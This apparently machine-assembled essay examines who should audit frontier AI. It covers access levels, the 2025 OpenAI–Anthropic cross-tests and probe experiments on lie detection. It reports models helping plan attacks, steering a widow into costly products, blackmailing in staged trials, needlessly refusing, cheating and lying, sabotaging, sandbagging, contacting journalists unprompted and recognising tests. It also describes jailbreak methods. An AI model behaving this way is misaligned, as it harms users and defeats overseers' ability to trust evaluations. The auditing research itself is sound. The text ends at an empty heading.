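# Who should be granted audit access to frontier AI systems: the developers themselves or independent third parties

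## What audit access is and who could be given it

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose system at or near the limit of what current technology can do. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the leading systems and keep the trained models on their own servers. Outsiders need the company's permission to examine such a model closely. Without it, they can test only the product that any customer can buy. Audit access covers the models, data, documents, staff and computing power that a person checking an AI system may use. The dispute is over whether to give it to the developer's own employees or to third parties, who neither built the system nor belong to the company that did.

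Evaluations and audits differ, although people often use the words interchangeably. An evaluation measures something, such as how often a model produces working attack code. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a structured examination of an organization's records, technology and statements, meant to assure others that the statements are true or that the organization meets a standard. An evaluator might report that three weeks of queries turned up no sign that a model helps with new kinds of cyberattack. An auditor might rerun a sample of the developer's own tests, compare the results with the published ones, and check whether the company followed its release rules. Most audits therefore include evaluations. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist, though they counted a few recent reviews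 as first examples at the lowest of four assurance levels. These levels grade how much confidence an audit's findings deserve.

The question became urgent in July of that year, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to some of its internal systems and staff. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to give external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but it does not define what is sufficient. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) criticize this omission in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report that the Royal United Services Institute, a London defense think tank, produced with Google's support.

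### What an audit examines

An audit most obviously examines the model, including what it can do and what it tends to do without being asked. It can also examine the safeguards, such as separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and monitoring for abuse. Finally, it can examine the company, including its procedures for deciding on a release, its security, and how it responds when an employee raises a concern.

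Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They call this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might show that a developer's main chatbot is well controlled but never see an internal research model with wider permissions and weaker safeguards. Or the company may loosen a filter or connect the chatbot to a new tool a week after the audit, so the finding no longer describes the system in use. A finding about security can mislead in the same way if the public service is well protected but the servers that store the model are not.

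Models used only inside the company deserve particular attention. A developer can keep its most dangerous system for its own staff, or offer it to selected customers with fewer restrictions, and tests of public products will miss it. Auditors can look for such systems by checking records of computing power. If a company's chips did far more work than its declared models required, an auditor has reason to ask what else the company trained. This accounting is technically hard, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to take claims about computing power largely on trust. When they wrote, they also knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

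### Levels of access

The usual terms for audit access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applied them to AI auditing and introduced another, "outside-the-box access".

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. That is enough to find out whether the system will help write malicious software when a user disguises the request. The developer's published documents cannot settle this, since they describe how the developer expects the system to behave. For that reason *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit. Its claim that black-box results are certain to match the system's behavior in practice seems too strong. The results cover only the inputs that the auditor tried,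 and Brundage and colleagues report that companies sometimes substitute a weaker version of a model under heavy load without telling evaluators. They also warn of models that deliberately underperform in tests.

White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's weights, the numbers set by training, and its activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes an input. Casper and colleagues illustrate the benefit with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor testing for political pandering could pose as a conservative, then as a liberal, and compare the answers. Even if the answers were identical across many trials, some other wording might produce a difference. With white-box access, she can record the activations from many such conversations and train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If no classifier can do it, the model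 probably doesn't represent the user's politics in a usable form, so it can hardly adapt its answers to them. A classifier could also fail because it is a poor one, and Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect, but black-box tests cannot provide this kind of evidence at all.

Grey-box access lies between the two and gives a partial view of the internals. An auditor might see, for example, the probability the model assigned to each possible next word.

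Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, source code, documents, logs and the people who made the decisions. It lets an auditor investigate where a fault came from and what the developer knew about it, which she can rarely learn from the weights alone. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used training datasets in which researchers found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An auditor with only the finished model might discover that it produces harmful content, but she would need the data to trace the content to its source, and the internal test reports to learn whether the company had already seen the problem and done nothing about it.

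An auditor can have access to every document but not the weights, or to the weights but not the documents, so these levels of access are less of a ranking than they seem. The terms for them also have no fixed meanings. For example, auditors use fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new examples, to find out whether a harmful ability remains despite the safety training. Casper and colleagues count permission to fine-tune as white-box access, Hurel and colleagues as grey-box, and Brundage and colleagues as outside-the-box. The public therefore learns little when a developer advertises "white-box access" unless the developer also lists what the auditor could do.

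Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat time as a separate part of access, alongside the model and information about the model. They note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest evaluations take more than 20 working days. Evaluators use the extra days to design tests for the particular model, fix tests that break and repeat those that gave odd results. An auditor with three days and full access to the weights might well learn less than one with a month and an ordinary interface.

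### The candidates

A developer's own staff have nearly every advantage as auditors. They can see the data, the weights and the internal discussions from the first day of training, and they have more computing power than any outside auditor. Some companies also have internal audit teams that are partly separate from the people who build products. Brundage and colleagues consider that separation too weak to reassure outsiders on its own.

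Rival developers have comparable skills and equipment, and they know from their own models where to look for problems. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems in 2025. But a competitor may benefit from finding faults or from what it learns during the audit, and two companies that audit each other may also have an incentive to be lenient.

Paid contractors could include penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their computer systems under agreed rules, as well as accounting and law firms. All of them already handle sensitive material, but few know frontier AI well, so an audit might need a lead firm with specialists working under it.

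Independent nonprofits have done much of the specialized work so far. METR tests how far models can carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend. Both are small; Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. Such organizations generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers.

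Public bodies have more staff and can claim to act for everyone. The UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff, and it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also tested models before release. But Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to match private salaries and that one institution should not hold too much power over AI. Their argument deserves attention, but Brundage works at AVERI, an institute devoted to AI auditing, and several co-authors work for evaluators that would gain business from the scheme.

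Finally, academics, security specialists and curious users test the public product without being invited. They choose their own questions and do not answer to the developer. They have only black-box access, and some of their methods break the terms of use, so a company can close their accounts or threaten to sue. A safe harbor is a company's promise not to do either when researchers act in good faith and within stated rules. It would remove that threat but would not give researchers deeper access.

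### Choosing, paying, seeing and publishing

Choosing between developers and third parties involves at least four decisions about each audit: who selects the auditor, who pays, how much the auditor may see, and who decides what the public may read.

The answers can combine in many ways. An uninvited researcher selects herself, covers her own costs, sees only outputs and can publish whatever she finds. A contractor may inspect the weights and publish nothing. A regulator could choose the auditor and require the developer to pay. A developer could also give a respected nonprofit access but keep most of the control by choosing it, paying it and retaining a redaction right, the contractual right to remove specified information from the report.

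An early standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, prohibits fees that depend on findings, but an auditor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to please the client. Brundage and colleagues list other sources of money, including insurers, an industry levy and a fund administered by a regulator, but recommend none of them yet because the evidence is thin. They suggest giving the full report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. This protects secrets, but the public must then trust whoever decides what to leave out.

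### Safety, competition, confidentiality and capture

Outside auditors may catch dangers that a developer misses or prefers to ignore, since a team under pressure to release a product can become too optimistic. The British and American institutes have found problems before release that developers then fixed. The opposing argument is that a developer's staff know the model best and can study it for months, whereas an outside auditor with only a few days may miss a danger and give the release unwarranted approval. Supporting auditors also takes safety engineers' time away from the model.

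Competition is also a reason both for and against independent audits. Careful developers pay for precautions that customers cannot observe, while careless ones can make the same promises more cheaply. Independent audits would help buyers tell them apart. But audits are expensive. Brundage and colleagues guess, with great uncertainty, at $300,000 to $600,000 for the lightest kind and several million dollars a year for the deepest. An established company can absorb such costs, but a startup might abandon a product because of them. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

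The main argument for secrecy is that a developer cannot recall a stolen model. Hurel and colleagues name seven kinds of security risk in outside access, including theft and credentials that still work after the evaluation ends, and they count state-sponsored actors among the possible thieves. An evaluator who studies a model's safety filters also learns how to get past them. But Casper and colleagues observe that other industries manage comparable risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Developers can keep the weights on their own servers and let auditors run analyses through a controlled interface. Developers also regularly try to hire one another's researchers, who may take more secrets with them than an auditor would. But the technical protections are new. Brundage and colleagues describe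 one trial of secure hardware, involving Anthropic and the UK institute, that had covered only small systems not in commercial use.

An overseer is captured when it serves the interests of the firm it oversees, whether through money, dependence on access or shared staff. Opponents of self-auditing can point to Boeing, which was itself certifying 96 percent of the parts of its 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. In an internal survey, 39 percent of the employees who were supposed to represent the American aviation regulator reported undue pressure from management. Defenders of internal auditing can cite Enron, the energy company whose outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to stop its fraud. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Evaluators of AI systems have another reason to be cautious, because a developer that dislikes one report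 can refuse them access to the next model. A captured outsider could do more harm than an obedient internal team, because readers already discount what a company says about itself.

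## Developers testing their own models and each other's

Developers already carry out most safety tests of frontier models themselves. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes programs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that combine automated tests with specialists' attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Some people make good arguments for leaving audits to developers as well.

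### The case for keeping audits in-house

One argument for developers testing their own models is that they can act on the results earlier. A team that tests a model during training can change the training when it finds a weakness. An outsider who first sees the model a week before release can do little except recommend a delay. Major models also appear often, roughly every 110 days according to an estimate cited in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). One of the longest outside evaluations could take up a quarter of that interval.

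Insiders can also interpret an odd result better. The cause might be a fault in the model, a bug in the test software or a recently changed setting. The developer's staff can check the training records, ask the engineer responsible and then rerun the test on the company's own chips, whereas an outsider has to ask for the computing power.

The need for secrecy is another reason to have insiders do the testing, since every outsider given access could leak sensitive information. Some methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities are themselves sensitive, so a developer may be unable to share them even with an auditor it trusts.

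This shows that developers can audit themselves well, though critics mainly doubt their willingness to do so. Outsiders may also think of tests that insiders would not. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) credits outsiders with specialized knowledge and new ways to probe a system.

### An internal audit function

Banks and listed companies typically check on their managers through an internal audit function, a department that examines the rest of the company and reports directly to the board of directors. Gomez and colleagues worked out how such a department could operate at a frontier AI developer.

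The chief audit executive, who heads the department, would list the company's main risks and the controls meant to contain them, then propose which controls to review in the coming months. The board would approve the plan. The department's staff would collect documents, logs and test results, interview employees and tell the board whether the controls worked.

Suppose the company has promised not to release any model that could help someone build a biological weapon. An audit of the model would check whether the company's test measures that ability and whether the filters stop a determined user. An audit of the surrounding systems would check who can reach the unreleased model and whether the logs would reveal misuse. An audit of governance would establish who can stop the release and who can overrule that person. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of models to cost the most, delay releases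 the most and go out of date the fastest, because attackers keep finding new methods. Audits of governance are cheap and stay valid longer, but they reveal much less about what the model can do.

Such a department could fill a gap. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have mostly examined particular abilities of individual models. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking whether a developer as a whole followed its own safety rules.

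The department's independence depends partly on who works in it. A company can hire its own auditors, contract the whole job to an outside firm, or appoint an internal head who brings in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in the mixed arrangement because it lets the company give different people different levels of access. An entirely external team would look more independent but would expose more secrets.

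Internal auditors can be fairly independent of the product teams, but hardly of the company. Reporting to the board protects them from a product manager who wants to meet a launch date, but much less from a founder who dominates the board. Gomez and colleagues cite a warning by Jonas Schuett that real independence is difficult in fast-moving, founder-led companies. Few people have the skills to audit a frontier model, and many of them probably work in the teams under review. The board also decides whether anyone outside the company hears the findings. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board, but it lets them give the job to insiders.

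### What developers want from third parties

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out the common position of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under this position, third-party assessments can complement a developer's internal processes but cannot replace them. The paper gives these assessments three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

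Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor might rerun a test, especially if the model scored just below a danger threshold. She might instead examine the test's design, such as whether a biology exam measures the ability to make a weapon or only textbook knowledge. Or she might check whether the evidence supports the release decision. METR has since done this with developers' risk reports and has not always agreed with them.

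Robustness means testing the same safety claim with methods the assessor chooses, including attacks on the safeguards. Supplementation means lending the developer skills or staff it lacks, for example in classified fields. Supplementation is closer to consulting than to auditing because the assessor helps produce the evidence.

The Frontier Model Forum has good reasons to be cautious about replication, since repeating a full set of tests is expensive and a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. But its scheme lets the developer decide when to invite outsiders and how deeply they may investigate. The Forum suggests a light check for models far from a danger threshold and a fuller one for models close to it, and the developer usually judges how close a model is from its own tests. If those tests underestimate the danger, the model may get only the light check, which is less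 likely to expose the mistake.

### The 2025 tests between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published their results together on August 27. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) reported on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

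Both teams had black-box access through the API, the interface that paying customers use to connect their own software to a model. Each company relaxed some of the filters that sit outside its models and would have blocked the test requests, so the results describe how the models themselves behaved. Users of ChatGPT or the Claude app might never have seen the same answers. Anthropic's researchers had to leave out tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, the working notes it writes before answering. But OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning and quoted from it.

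Anthropic automated most of its testing of OpenAI's models. A version of Claude worked from 250 short instructions, playing users and inventing situations for the models to respond to. Claude also scored the conversations, nearly always without being told which model it was judging. The main scores for misuse came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and 250 longer ones.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did poorly. When their instructions encouraged cooperation, they gave detailed help with requests such as planning terrorist attacks, often without needing a pretext. In one conversation, a 68-year-old widow said she was worried about volatile markets, and GPT-4.1 drew up an investment plan that put her money into risky products and roughly tripled her fees. The reasoning model o3 resisted misuse about as well as Claude or better in most of these tests. But it needlessly refused requests in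 about 4 percent of the conversations, compared with less than 1 percent for Sonnet 4. In a separate set of staged scenarios, it resorted to blackmail in 9 percent of trials. Every model from either company except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy.

OpenAI tested whether two Claude models would follow their instructions, resist manipulation, avoid inventing facts and behave honestly under pressure. Both scored perfectly on a test of guarding a password, as did o3. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, although OpenAI attributed much of the gap on one benchmark to scoring errors. Putting a harmful question in the past tense sometimes worked as a jailbreak. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time. This kept their errors low, but when they did answer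 one set of short questions, their ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same as o3's. OpenAI also ran the models through 13 staged work situations, built with Apollo Research, 100 times each to see whether they would cheat and then lie about it, and Sonnet 4 and o3 did so least often.

It is harder to tell what each company found that the other had not already reported. Neither account clearly separates faults the model's owner had missed from faults it knew about but had not published. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's criticisms mostly matched problems it was already working on. Anthropic's clearest addition was in areas OpenAI did not usually test, such as whistleblowing. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 was running a city's water supply during a drought and emailed journalists about unfair rationing without being told to, though the tester had planted a list of press contacts. OpenAI documented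 Claude's past-tense weakness and, more surprisingly, found that Sonnet 4 with reasoning off was much better than Opus 4 with reasoning on at resisting students who tried to trick a math tutor into giving the answer. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that OpenAI's tests had given them new evidence on robustness and instruction following.

The exercise also supports the argument that insiders know their own models best. Bowman and colleagues tested OpenAI's models with software built for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6 percent of the conversations. In a test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's, but most of the difference arose because the software discarded the OpenAI models' reasoning between turns. OpenAI found that its automatic scorer had marked many of Claude's more tactful refusals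 as failures.

Even with better software, some doubt would have remained, because models from both companies sometimes remarked that they were probably being tested. Their good behavior may not carry over to ordinary use, and a developer's own tests have the same weakness. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to generalize from test results to other settings.

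None of the findings could have stopped a release, because customers were already using all six models.

### Attempts to repeat the exercise

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have repeated their 2025 tests of each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that they had come close to doing so. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that story, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a binding agreement earlier in the year. Each company would have tested the other's commercial models through the API and promised not to keep the other's data. The agreement would have excluded unreleased models, so the access would have been no deeper than in 2025.

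Accounts of what happened next differ. On September 22, Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the talks as still under way. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote for an investors' website that the deal had reached the contract stage and then fallen through. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside evaluators, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists no rival developer among them.

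Anthropic's researchers had predicted in 2025 that such exercises would remain a small part of their safety work. They found that coordinating them took a lot of work, and thought they could reach more people with less effort by publishing their tests for anyone to run.

### Rivals as auditors

Although rivals can gain from exposing each other's faults, the 2025 reports were fairly generous. Anthropic rated o3 and o4-mini at least as highly as its own models overall, and OpenAI ranked Claude first at following its operator's instructions when a user contradicted them. But a rival can distort a comparison through its choice of tests. OpenAI had designed most of its staged work situations to catch its own smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults. Such tests may miss weaknesses specific to another company's model. A less scrupulous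 auditor could instead pick the tests its competitor was most likely to fail.

A company that expects to be audited in return next year may prefer to write a mild report now, and both companies gain if the public concludes that the industry is safe. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged results before publication, which Anthropic said was to avoid misunderstandings. This lets the developer of the tested model correct mistakes, but it also lets them ask for gentler wording. Nothing in the two reports suggests that either company did so, and both contain embarrassing details. However, readers cannot easily check, because the reports print only excerpts from the conversations.

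Trade secrets caused friction almost immediately. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* noted that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools the same month, over claims that OpenAI's programmers had used Claude while building new GPT models. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to improve competing products. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reported that the ban concerned a different OpenAI team from the one involved in the testing. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the ban and the testing were unrelated, and Nicholas Carlini, one of Anthropic's testers, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

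The suspicion is understandable, since thousands of conversations with a competitor's model can reveal its faults but also help train a competing one. The promise in the 2026 draft not to keep data was meant to address this, but each company would have had to trust the other to honor it. Deeper access would increase the risk, because a rival that inspected the weights or training data would see what the two companies compete over. Audits between rivals are therefore likely to stay close to black-box access.

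Competition law restricts them further. Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit agreements between companies that restrain competition. Exchanging sensitive information with a rival can be illegal under both, even if the companies never discuss prices. Launch dates and research plans can count as sensitive, because a company that knows its competitor's next product is late or weak can relax its own efforts. A worthy purpose does not by itself make an agreement legal. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over technical talks with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust, in which the carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning it better than the law required.

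The 2025 exercise carried little of this risk, since the companies tested products already on sale and published what they found. But an audit of unreleased models would show a competitor what the next product could do and perhaps when it would arrive. If the two companies then agreed to delay that product, they would be jointly limiting what customers could buy, even if the delay was sensible. Wider cooperation could make such an audit look more suspicious. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that the three competitors were already working together on safety problems.

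Companies in other industries reduce the legal risk with a "clean team", a small group that sees the rival's information and passes on only what colleagues may lawfully know. An AI developer could do the same, but it might have to keep some of its best safety researchers away from its own models for months. A simpler option would be for a neutral evaluator to test both companies' models and give each only its own results. The evaluator might still carry secrets from one client to the next, a risk that Anthropic has tried to limit by setting three levels of access for outsiders.

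## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with black-box access, and competitors are unlikely to grant each other more. How much this limits an auditor depends on what she is trying to find out. Researchers at first argued about these limits mostly from general principles, but some have since measured them by giving auditors different amounts of access and comparing the results.

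### The 2024 argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box tests can reveal a model's faults but can hardly rule them out, because an auditor can try only a few of the possible prompts. She would probably miss a backdoor, a secret trigger that makes a model misbehave, because she would have to type it by chance. A developer that knows her questions in advance can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

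White-box access lets an auditor search for harmful behavior with less guesswork. The auditor can compute gradients, which measure how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output, and use them to revise a prompt step by step to make a harmful answer more likely. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so human testers would rarely think of them. The auditor can also alter the model's activations directly and check whether doing so reveals harmful behavior that the prompts did not.

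Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from white-box methods, although the attackers could not see inside either model. They developed the prompts on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and then tried them on the closed ones. Casper and colleagues treat this as evidence for white-box methods, but it also means that outsiders can get some of the benefit without deep access. The researchers also acknowledge that prompts written by people remain among the best attacks on language models.

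Casper and colleagues also worried that black-box audits would become the norm through habit and lobbying. In 2021, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as input-output testing. They call this unsubstantiated. But they don't claim that deep access guarantees a good audit, since an auditor with the wrong incentives can waste it.

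In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested the argument more directly with an auditing game, in which researchers prepare a model with a known flaw and ask others to find it. Teams searched a language model for a hidden objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to the API did not.

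This result favors deeper access, but a team with only the training data might also have succeeded, in which case the developer could have kept the weights to itself. Other evidence suggests that deeper access helps less. Goyal and colleagues cite work by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, who found that white-box detectors of deception were only slightly better than black-box ones.

### How to measure the value of access

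Goyal and colleagues varied model access, data and computing power to find out how much each adds to an audit, and whether a developer that refuses one could offer another instead.

The lowest level of model access provides only the model's final answer, and the next adds the numerical score behind that answer. Further levels add the hidden layers, the stages of calculation between a neural network's input and its output. The researchers opened these one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. They measured data by the number of queries, and computing power by the size of the probe, a small neural network that stands in for the auditor. They counted the probe's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

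For each audit, the researchers chose a property whose true value they knew, such as whether an answer was a lie. They trained the probe to estimate that property from the permitted information, then tested the probe on new cases. They repeated this for every combination of access, queries and probe size, then drew level curves joining the combinations that gave equally good audits.

If an auditor can do as well with 100 queries and access to the model's activations as with 1,000 queries alone, the developer could offer 900 extra queries instead of the activations. But if no number of queries makes up for the missing activations, the auditor needs them.

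The researchers ran each combination 64 times with different random choices, and the curves plot the best of the 64 runs. This makes the probes look somewhat better than they would in a real audit, where the auditor cannot check her attempts against the truth and keep the best one. But a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

### Measuring a fairness gap

The fairness gap is the absolute difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

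fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

If a lender's model approves 60 percent of applicants in one group and 50 percent in the other, the gap is 0.1. An auditor who doesn't know these rates can estimate them by submitting applications, half from each group. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / m + 0.5 × 0.5 / m)

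where m is the number of applications per group. With 100 queries, m is 50 and the standard error is about 0.099, almost as large as the gap itself. The auditor could easily measure no gap at all, or one twice the true size. With 10,000 queries, the standard error falls to 0.0099 and the gap is unmistakable. She would need about 400 queries for the gap to be twice the standard error.

Her estimate would also be less precise if she couldn't choose whose applications to submit. If only 20 of her 100 applications came from the first group, the standard error would rise to about 0.123.

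Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that sort inputs into two categories. Each classifier used five input numbers, one of which marked the group. They rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalized others for it, so the gaps between the groups varied widely. They trained the probe on 1,155 of these classifiers and tested it on 253 others. For each estimate, the probe received between 4 and 100 queries, split equally between the groups, along with the classifier's responses.

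More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the model's yes-or-no answers alone were enough for an accurate estimate.

It makes sense that access added little, because the fairness gap is a property of the model's outputs, which the auditor can observe directly. The finding that computing power matters is less convincing. Subtracting one average from the other takes almost no computing power, but none of the input formats gave the probe the two averages. With 100 queries, the main format gave it 5,450 numbers, which the smaller probes had to compress through layers of one or two artificial neurons. Some of the benefit of a larger probe therefore probably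 comes from the experiment's design. The probe had also trained on more than a thousand similar models with known gaps, an advantage few auditors have.

### Catching a developer that swaps answers

Fairness audits rely on the developer to report the model's real answers. If an auditor submits a loan application that the model would reject, a dishonest developer could run a similar application that the model approves and report that result instead.

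Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they found a similar input that received the opposite answer with about the same confidence, and substituted the model's response to that input for its response to the query. The probe had to tell these swapped responses from honest ones. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen swapped response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

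The probe scored about 0.5 when it received only the yes-or-no answer, regardless of its size or the number of queries it had trained on. On average, the numerical score behind the answer added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains details of the swapped application that later layers discard. Increasing the number of queries to each training model helped up to about 100 queries, and larger probes rarely helped.

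Matching the confidence made the swaps much harder to catch. When the researchers just used the nearest input with the opposite answer, that input tended to lie close to the borderline between yes and no, so the model's score was unusually close to zero. This alone exposed nearly every swap. An auditor might therefore need little access to catch a careless cheat, but she can't know in advance how careful the cheat will be.

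The simulated developer was still fairly honest about the internals, since it supplied genuine activations, though for the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues expect that forging several layers of activations would be harder than changing one answer, but they did not test this. An auditor who can run the model herself doesn't have to rely on the developer, because she can submit the application and read the answer directly.

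### Detecting lies in language models

The third task used much larger models, but none of the leading developers' closed systems. Goyal and colleagues audited Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, which have public weights and between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. The conversations came from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies.

In the conversations used for training, a user asked whether a simple statement was true. The system prompt, which the user doesn't see, instructed the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. In one example, Llama replied that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a type of traditional cuisine.

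The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt. The researchers then added a summary of the probabilities the model had assigned to the words in its reply, and then activations from up to six depths of the network. They varied the number of training conversations from 100 to 3,000 and tested the probe on statements that were not in its training data.

The table gives average AUROC scores from Goyal and colleagues for their largest probe. Each level of access includes the levels before it.

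| Model | Reply text, 100 conversations | Reply text, 3,000 | Word probabilities added, 3,000 | One hidden layer added, 100 | One hidden layer added, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.614 | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.791 | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.688 | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.697 | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

Most of the benefit of looking inside the model came from one hidden layer, the one nearest the output. Access to that layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layer, slightly below the 0.92 with 100 conversations and one hidden layer.

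How well extra conversations made up for lacking access to a hidden layer differed greatly between models. For Mistral, 3,000 conversations without this access gave better results than 100 with it. The two were about equal for Gemma, but for Qwen the 3,000 conversations gave much worse results. A regulator that based an access rule on the Mistral results might therefore give auditors of Qwen too little access.

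With 3,000 training conversations, making the probe 25 times larger improved the score by at most 0.035. Even logistic regression, a standard statistical method with no hidden layers, did about as well as the best neural probes in most cases. But these results are weak evidence of how much computing power an outside evaluator needs in total, because the experiment considered only the size of the probe. An evaluator who gives a frontier model long tasks may use far more computing power to run the model than to run the probe.

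### Lies the probe had not trained on

The probes earned their near-perfect scores on lies of the same kind as those in training. Goyal and colleagues also tested them, without retraining, on three other kinds. In the first, a user stated a harmful purpose and asked whether the model knew the answer to a dangerous question, and the model falsely said it didn't. In the second, the model deliberately chose the wrong answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question. In the third, it misdescribed its own character, for example by claiming to be selfish when it normally called itself supportive.

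With access to all the layers and the most training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probes did best on false self-descriptions, scoring about 0.8 for both Llama and Gemma. On deliberately wrong choices, they scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing, but 0.74 for Qwen.

More access sometimes lowered the probes' scores. On the deliberately wrong choices, probes that had only the text and word probabilities scored 0.57 for Llama and 0.56 for Mistral, slightly better than probes with access to every layer. But for Qwen's false denials of knowledge, full access raised the score from 0.63 to 0.87. Increasing the training set from 100 to 3,000 conversations lowered the average score on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028 whenever the probe had hidden layers. Larger probes scored slightly higher.

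Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognize the instruction to deceive rather than lying itself. The probes never received the system prompt, but the model did, so its activations could contain information about the prompt. False self-descriptions fit this explanation because their system prompts can also tell the model to lie. The other two kinds of lie involved no such instruction.

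This matters for audits of dangerous abilities, because a model that deliberately picks wrong answers to questions about weapons will look less capable than it is. An auditor who had tested her lie detector only on staged lies might believe it was almost infallible and then miss this behavior, in which case white-box access would have made her more confident in a wrong conclusion.

### Turning the evidence into levels of access

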